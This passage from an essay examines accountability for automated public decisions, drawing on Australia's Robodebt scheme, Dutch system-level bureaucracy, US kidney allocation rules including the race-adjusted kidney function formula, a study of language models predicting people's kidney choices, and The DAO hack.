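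Someone who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then spends the other 13 on benefits has an annual income of A$26,000. Divided by 26, this comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The person correctly declared no income while on benefits, but the average suggests that she hid A$1,000 every time. To show what this could cost her, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real income tests were more complicated.)

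| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Total for the 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$13,000 |
| Benefit correctly paid | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | A$50 | A$650 |
| False debt | none | A$450 | A$5,850 |

Averaging moves A$13,000 of her income from the first half of the year, when she worked, to the second half, when she earned nothing. The annual total stays correct, which may have made the method look sound, but she received benefits only in the second half.

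The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, pointed out that many people on benefits have uneven earnings. Students, for example, may work mainly in the holidays, and the Australian tax year does not match the academic year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes him saying he had warned about the mistake in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

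A recipient could clear a false debt by proving what she had earned in each fortnight, perhaps several years earlier. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to her. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a centre for research on technology and law, told the inquiry that people had no effective access to human arbiters because there was no functional appeals process. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of the software as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules that could not go beyond its defined actions.

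A few people had the competence and power to overrule debts raised by Australia's automated Robodebt system. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside several debts because average income does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body, but the department did not appeal and kept raising debts in the same way. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so few other recipients could learn from them. Carney was a much better reviewer than any law on automated decisions requires, but he could correct only the cases that came before him.

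By the time Robodebt ended in November 2019, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some recipients went without food and some took their own lives.

### What the inquiries found

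The government set up a Royal Commission in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Her report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came to be used, and wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest. For example, officials showed remarkably little interest in whether it was legal. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the legislation.

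The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. It proposes that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain in plain language how their systems work, and that they publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggests a body to monitor and audit such systems. Publication alone might have exposed Robodebt early, since Whiteford recognised the fault as soon as he understood the calculation. The *Report* also recommends that departments consult front-line staff when they design a programme, attach legal advice to new proposals, and bring important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials.

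The government cancelled or refunded the debts and agreed to pay compensation. It distributed about A$112 million in 2022 under an earlier settlement. After an appeal, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered claims, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

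The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct, but later reversed that decision. It published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they prepared the proposal for a cabinet committee. In 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The NACC referred neither official to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

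The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had criticised him over what he told the cabinet. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC instead attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The NACC's findings concern corruption in a few specific events, so an official cleared of it could still have been careless or failed to ask an obvious question.

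The settlement shows that a government can agree to pay compensation while very few individuals answer for what happened. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze argues that people closely connected with a system through their work should take responsibility for its mistakes, even if they did not control or foresee them, much as parents do for a child's behaviour. This means explaining what went wrong, apologising and putting it right. It gives officials who were not to blame a way to respond, but those who were to blame might find it a comfortable substitute for admitting their own part.

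Robodebt also counts against relying only on Green's institutional oversight. Elected politicians approved the scheme on misleading information. Green's demand for evidence would have helped if someone outside the department had tested averaging on real pay records. A vote without such a test would have added little protection.

### Was this agency laundering?

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, use "agency laundering" to mean obscuring one's responsibility by involving something else in an action. They imagine a university department head who wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters. She hands the decision to a committee she has filled with people she knows will abolish it. When the supporters complain, she tells them that the committee decided. On their definition, someone launders her agency if five conditions hold.

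1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it.
3. She presents the other's actions as having some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far she herself caused the result.
5. As a consequence, she fails to account properly for what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another head of department might set up a committee because she believes in democratic decisions, while also expecting it to abolish the subject. She owes her colleagues an explanation for setting it up, and she can give a truthful one.

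The Department of Human Services clearly meets the first two conditions, since recovering debts was its job and it used software to raise them. It also meets the third, because it treated averages as reliable enough to demand money. The fourth is harder to establish. Recipients knew that the government was pursuing them, and nobody supposed that a computer had started the scheme by itself. But they could not easily see that the department had chosen to treat an average as proof, because using a figure from tax records made that choice look like a fact about their own dishonesty. The fifth condition holds too, since recipients who asked for a justification had to find old payslips instead of receiving one. The department therefore seems to have laundered its agency in its dealings with recipients.

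The concept fits the two findings of corruption less well. The NACC found that Withnell misled other officials and Wilson misled the Ombudsman about the policy. Both could have done so even if clerks had divided the incomes by 26 by hand.

Laundering does not have to be deliberate. In 2017, Facebook's advertising system let journalists aim an advertisement at users in a category called "Jew hater", which algorithms had created from what users wrote in their profiles. The company said it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues accept this but still call it a clear case of laundering. The concept is therefore useful for large organisations, where nobody may have planned to hide anything. The charge is also milder than the comparison with money laundering suggests, because a money launderer knows that the money came from crime.

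Under this definition, a human reviewer can be the intermediary just as well as a machine can. Suppose the housing council knows that its officer has two minutes for each letter and cannot see the starting date. It still has him sign every refusal and tells applicants that an experienced officer has considered their case. The council has then used the officer's signature to hide its own choice of program, and he will probably take the blame when an applicant finds the mistake.

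## Are the people bound by an automated rule its authors?

The housing applicant may accept that her refusal was an honest mistake and still ask who had the right to decide how her years would count. The council can reply that elected councillors passed the points rule, so in Rousseau's terms she shared in making it as a citizen and obeys it as a subject. But the councillors never voted on the date from which her years are counted.

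### From the counter to the code

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, trace how computers moved discretion, the freedom to decide how a rule applies, from officials to designers. In one of their cases, the Dutch student grant, officials once decided almost everything themselves. They gave women less because women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department turned down a student he had seen arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of organisation a street-level bureaucracy.

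In the mid-1960s the grants office began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided, which made the office a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 it was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which students enter their own data and most of the staff design, link and maintain systems.

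The designers now choose definitions, settle what vague terms mean and decide which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as a form of legislation. Designers programmed the students' travel scheme using their own interpretation of the law, which a court rejected. Automation also brought a real benefit, since an official can no longer treat a student less favourably for owning a car.

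*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the designers' influence had grown. Agencies' computers now pass information and decisions to one another. When a Dutch town registers a birth, its computer notifies the agency that pays child benefit. That agency's computer, which decided 77% of cases in 2014, then sends its decision to a third agency. Even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, which programmers had patched for years. Data analysts have also gained discretion, for example in choosing which patterns suggest fraud. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve changes, but the people who propose those changes largely determine the options.

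Some researchers doubt that discretion has moved as far as this suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite work by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff still interpret rules, but out of sight. A housing officer who decides whether a box room counts as a bedroom is interpreting the rule, even if he only types a number.

### Amending a law by programming it

The program counted years from the latest registration, which in effect amended the council's rule. If a councillor had proposed this change, people who had moved could have objected before the vote. The programmer made the change without a vote, and nobody outside her company knew about it.

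The legal scholar Danielle Citron reported in 2008 that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Linking databases can also change a law. Zouridis and colleagues note that agencies reuse one another's data even when its meaning is only approximately the same. Suppose a law grants a benefit to people whose current income is low, but the software uses last year's income from the tax office. Someone who lost her job in January would be refused in February, although no legislature had decided that last year's earnings should count.

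Officials have always altered laws by interpreting them, and no legislature told the grants office to pay women less. But an official's reading affects the cases on his desk, and a colleague may read the law differently, while a designer's reading applies to everyone from the first day. A designer's misreading is also easier to correct once someone finds it, because there is only one program to change.

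Bovens and Zouridis want parliaments to review how agencies will program a new law, and agencies to publish their decision trees online. They also recommend hardship clauses for cases the program does not fit. Elected representatives could not debate every software update, but they could identify the important ones with a simple test. A council, for example, could run 1,000 old applications through the program before and after an update. If 30 applicants got a different answer, the programmer would have changed the rule, and the councillors should vote on the change.

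### Who gets a kidney?

People affected by the American system for allocating kidneys from dead donors helped write its automated rule, and their involvement is unusually well documented. More than 100,000 people are waiting, and the software coordinates roughly 15,000 transplants a year, according to a talk by David Robinson at the research institute Data & Society. Robinson later wrote a book about the system, *Voices in the Code*.

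When a kidney becomes available, the software sorts the patients who could receive it into groups, based on blood type, distance and how long the kidney is likely to last, and then ranks each group by points. Under the rules introduced in 2014, a patient gets one point for each year of waiting, one or two for a good match on certain immune proteins, and four for having donated an organ. A patient whose immune system would reject almost any donor's kidney can get about 200 points, because a suitable one is rarely available.

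Congress required in 1984 that the organ allocation system follow "established medical criteria". But medicine cannot show that donating an organ deserves as much credit as four years on the waiting list. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that many more people could benefit from each kidney than can receive it, so someone has to make a moral choice.

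Doctors in Seattle faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when they had four dialysis machines to clean the blood of people whose kidneys had failed. They let a committee of laypeople, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, choose among the medically suitable patients. The members judged individual patients without a clear rule. The committee reportedly favoured men with families to support, and it closed after a public outcry. In the present system, members of the public help to write the rule but do not choose the patients.

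Patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rule. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system, publishes proposed changes for comment. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), simulates their effects and reports on the results.

Between 2004 and 2014, the network considered three proposals. The first would have given each kidney to whoever stood to gain the most years of life. Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023), the transcript of a panel discussion with Robinson, reports that in simulations this raised the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties from 7% to 23% and cut the share going to people in their fifties by about half. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease,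 argued that the proposal would punish him for looking after his kidneys for so long. Many others also objected, and the network dropped the proposal.

The second proposal would have given the best fifth of kidneys to the patients expected to live longest and matched the rest by age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government considered this unlawful age discrimination. The third proposal, adopted in 2014, kept the special treatment of the best fifth but allocated the rest mainly by waiting time.

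A British example shows how much such decisions depend on technical details. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a system that is also designed to maximise benefit but seems to leave some younger patients with no chance of a liver, however ill they are. It counts survival only over the next five years, so the decades a young patient might gain after that add nothing to her score.

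The American debate also largely left out geography. The network offered organs first within fixed zones, so a patient's chances depended heavily on where she lived, but Robinson found hardly any discussion of this in thousands of pages of records. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued. Her suit led the network to replace the lung zones within days with circles around the donor's hospital, a change it had not attempted in ten years of consultation. It later did the same for kidneys.

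### When does waiting begin?

The 2014 rule also changed how the network counted waiting time, the issue over which the housing applicant lost her flat. Previously, waiting began when a doctor put the patient on the list, so people with good access to doctors started earlier. Under the new rule, a patient's time on dialysis counts even if she joins the list much later. Robinson reports that the racial gap in transplant rates then narrowed considerably.

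Another cause of delay remained in the formulas that laboratories commonly used to estimate kidney function. A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to earn waiting time once her estimate falls to 20 millilitres per minute or below. The formulas raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 to 18%, according to HCPLive, a medical news site. They relied on studies that had found higher levels of creatinine, a waste product, in Black people's blood.

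Suppose a Black patient's estimate would be 19 without the adjustment. Raising it by 16% gives 22, so she does not qualify, although a white patient with the same test result, age and sex does. She has to wait until her unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.2. If it falls by 2 a year, she starts earning waiting time 1.4 years later than she would have without the adjustment. The adjustment was in the laboratory's formula, so someone could have read the entire allocation rule without finding it.

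OPTN banned such formulas from 27 July 2022. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that its board voted unanimously that December to restore the lost waiting time. Hospitals had until January 2024 to notify everyone on their lists and submit corrections for the Black patients affected, according to SRTR (2024). One patient told Good Morning America that her starting date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

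By June 2025, 21,119 patients had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's summary of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The researchers associated the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). The increase was short-term, and the study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may account for some of it.

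Hospitals must still check newly listed patients, and a proposal described by OPTN (2025) would require them to tell patients the outcome of a correction within ten working days of receiving it. The policy came too late for anyone who died waiting before 2023. It also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so each patient who moved up the list moved ahead of others who had done nothing wrong. Those other patients had no right to places they held only because of a faulty formula, but the network owed them an explanation too.

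### Asking a language model what people want

An agency might hope to avoid ten years of meetings by having a language model predict what the public would decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices between imaginary kidney patients with those of several models from 2024 and 2025. In 14 comparisons that varied patients' age, drinking and number of dependants, about 17% of people's answers differed from the most common choice. The researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, and at most about 6% of its answers differed from its usual ones.

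The models also weighed factors differently from people. People generally gave more weight to a patient's age than to drinking, while many models gave more weight to drinking. When the researchers offered the option of flipping a coin, people were more willing to use it than the models, most of which almost never did. Further training on 3,960 human decisions raised the best model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%. But when the trained models chose a coin flip, the person had usually made a choice instead.

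Newer models may predict people's choices better, but even a perfect prediction would show only what people think before they discuss the question. Robinson found that the kidney debate changed participants' views of what was fair. Participants in these experiments tended to favour patients with more dependants, as the Seattle committee reportedly did, but the national rule gives no points for dependants. A model that copied first reactions would bring back a preference that people publicly criticised decades earlier.

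### Agreeing to be bound by code

The investors in a fund called The DAO came much closer than kidney patients to consenting to a program. The fund ran on Ethereum, a network whose users jointly keep a record of programs and of payments in a currency called ether. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested ether worth about US$150 million. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any explanation in ordinary language.

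In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in the procedure for leaving the fund. The program paid departing members before reducing their balances, so the attacker could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. The attacker diverted about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

Most people called this theft, but the code had allowed every payment, and the investors had agreed to the code. In July, most of Ethereum's users switched to a version of the record that returned the ether to the investors. A minority kept the original record, which survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

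The majority could say that investors had agreed to a fund and accepted the code as a means of running it, but that nobody had chosen the flaw. The minority could answer that an agreement to follow code means little if a majority of users can undo any result they dislike. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that a community should decide in advance who may correct a program, and on what grounds. Ethereum's users had to improvise an informal poll, with votes weighted by the amount of ether each person held. Most holders didn't vote, and those who did didn't have to be investors in The DAO.

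The code was public, so any investor could have checked it for flaws before paying in. Very few had the skill to do so, which makes investors' consent weaker evidence that they had accepted the code's consequences. Users who disagreed about the result could at least split into groups and keep separate records, whereas the housing applicant cannot set up a second waiting list with its own flats.

### Conditions on delegation

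Legislatures have long let expert agencies make rules that the public did not write. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, sets out the conditions that American administrative law places on such delegation. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, concerns using AI systems to govern AI, but the conditions are also useful for judging simpler programs.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. The agency must usually announce a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. It must give its true reasons, not justifications it thought of afterwards. Judges can check whether the agency did these things even if they lack the expertise to judge the rule itself. Congress can also take back the power it delegated.

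| Condition | Kidney allocation | The housing program |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Medical criteria", which leave the moral choices open | "Each full year", which leaves the starting date open |
| Public comment | On each proposed change to the rule | None on the starting date |
| Reasons | Published proposals and simulations | None that the officer or applicant can see |
| Independent review | By SRTR and the courts | None before the letters go out |
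| Revocation | The board can amend the rule, and Congress can overrule the board | The council can withdraw the program, if it learns of the problem |

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because American courts have accepted very vague principles. The requirement to give true reasons is harder to meet. If a language model drafted a plausible defence of the starting date after the refusal, that defence would not satisfy the requirement, because it would have played no part in the choice of date.

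In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. If judges need not accept an expert agency's reading of a law, there seems to be little reason for anyone to accept a programmer's reading of "each full year" just because it is already in the software.

### Does consultation make people authors?

These conditions keep a delegated rule answerable to the legislature, but they don't make the people who comment on it its authors. Grawe could argue against the first kidney proposal but not veto it. On a board of 40, ten patients and donors could lose every vote 30 to 10. In Rousseau's account, citizens who are outvoted have still shared in making the law, unlike someone who only submits a comment. Most American patients share authorship of the kidney rule only distantly, as voters who elect the Congress that created the system.

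Consultation is more useful for the other test of self-legislation, which asks whether everyone bound by a rule could have agreed to it. Officials who try to answer this alone can easily overlook someone. According to Robinson, maximising years of life appealed particularly to doctors, who saw every year of life as equally good. Grawe told them what the rule would mean for a person whose disease progresses slowly. Whether or not he had a vote, his speech was evidence that some patients could not reasonably be expected to accept the proposal.

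This evidence is imperfect. People with time and money are more likely to attend meetings, so Robinson recommends paying for things like childcare and food to help others attend. He also says participants never reached consensus but arrived at "a kind of earned, mutual acquiescence", partly because the process had worn them down. Acceptance that comes from exhaustion does not show that the result is fair.

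Consultation can therefore help to justify a rule without making the people consulted its authors. People are authors of a rule only if they or their representatives can also find out what the program does and change it. The town's residents could become authors of the starting date if the council published it, debated it and put it to a vote.

### People without a vote

Some of the people a rule affects can't vote on it. Robinson mentions children, people with profound disabilities and temporary members of a community. Others never come to the attention of those who write the rule. American regulators grade hospitals on how well their transplants succeed, and one surgeon said, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world". A hospital may therefore refuse to put a patient on the waiting list because she has nobody to look after her at home, and she then gets no benefit from a fair ranking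 of the people on it.

Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it, which would give these people a claim to consideration whether or not they can vote. They need someone with a duty to speak for them when others write the rule, and someone to check afterwards how it has treated them. An auditor who looked only at the waiting list would miss everyone hospitals had kept off it.

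They are also owed correction without having to ask for it. OPTN made hospitals search their lists for patients who had lost waiting time, whereas Robodebt left people to disprove debts they didn't owe. If the housing council followed OPTN's example, it would give the applicant her five points, search its files for everyone else who had moved while waiting, and write to those who had left the list after a refusal.
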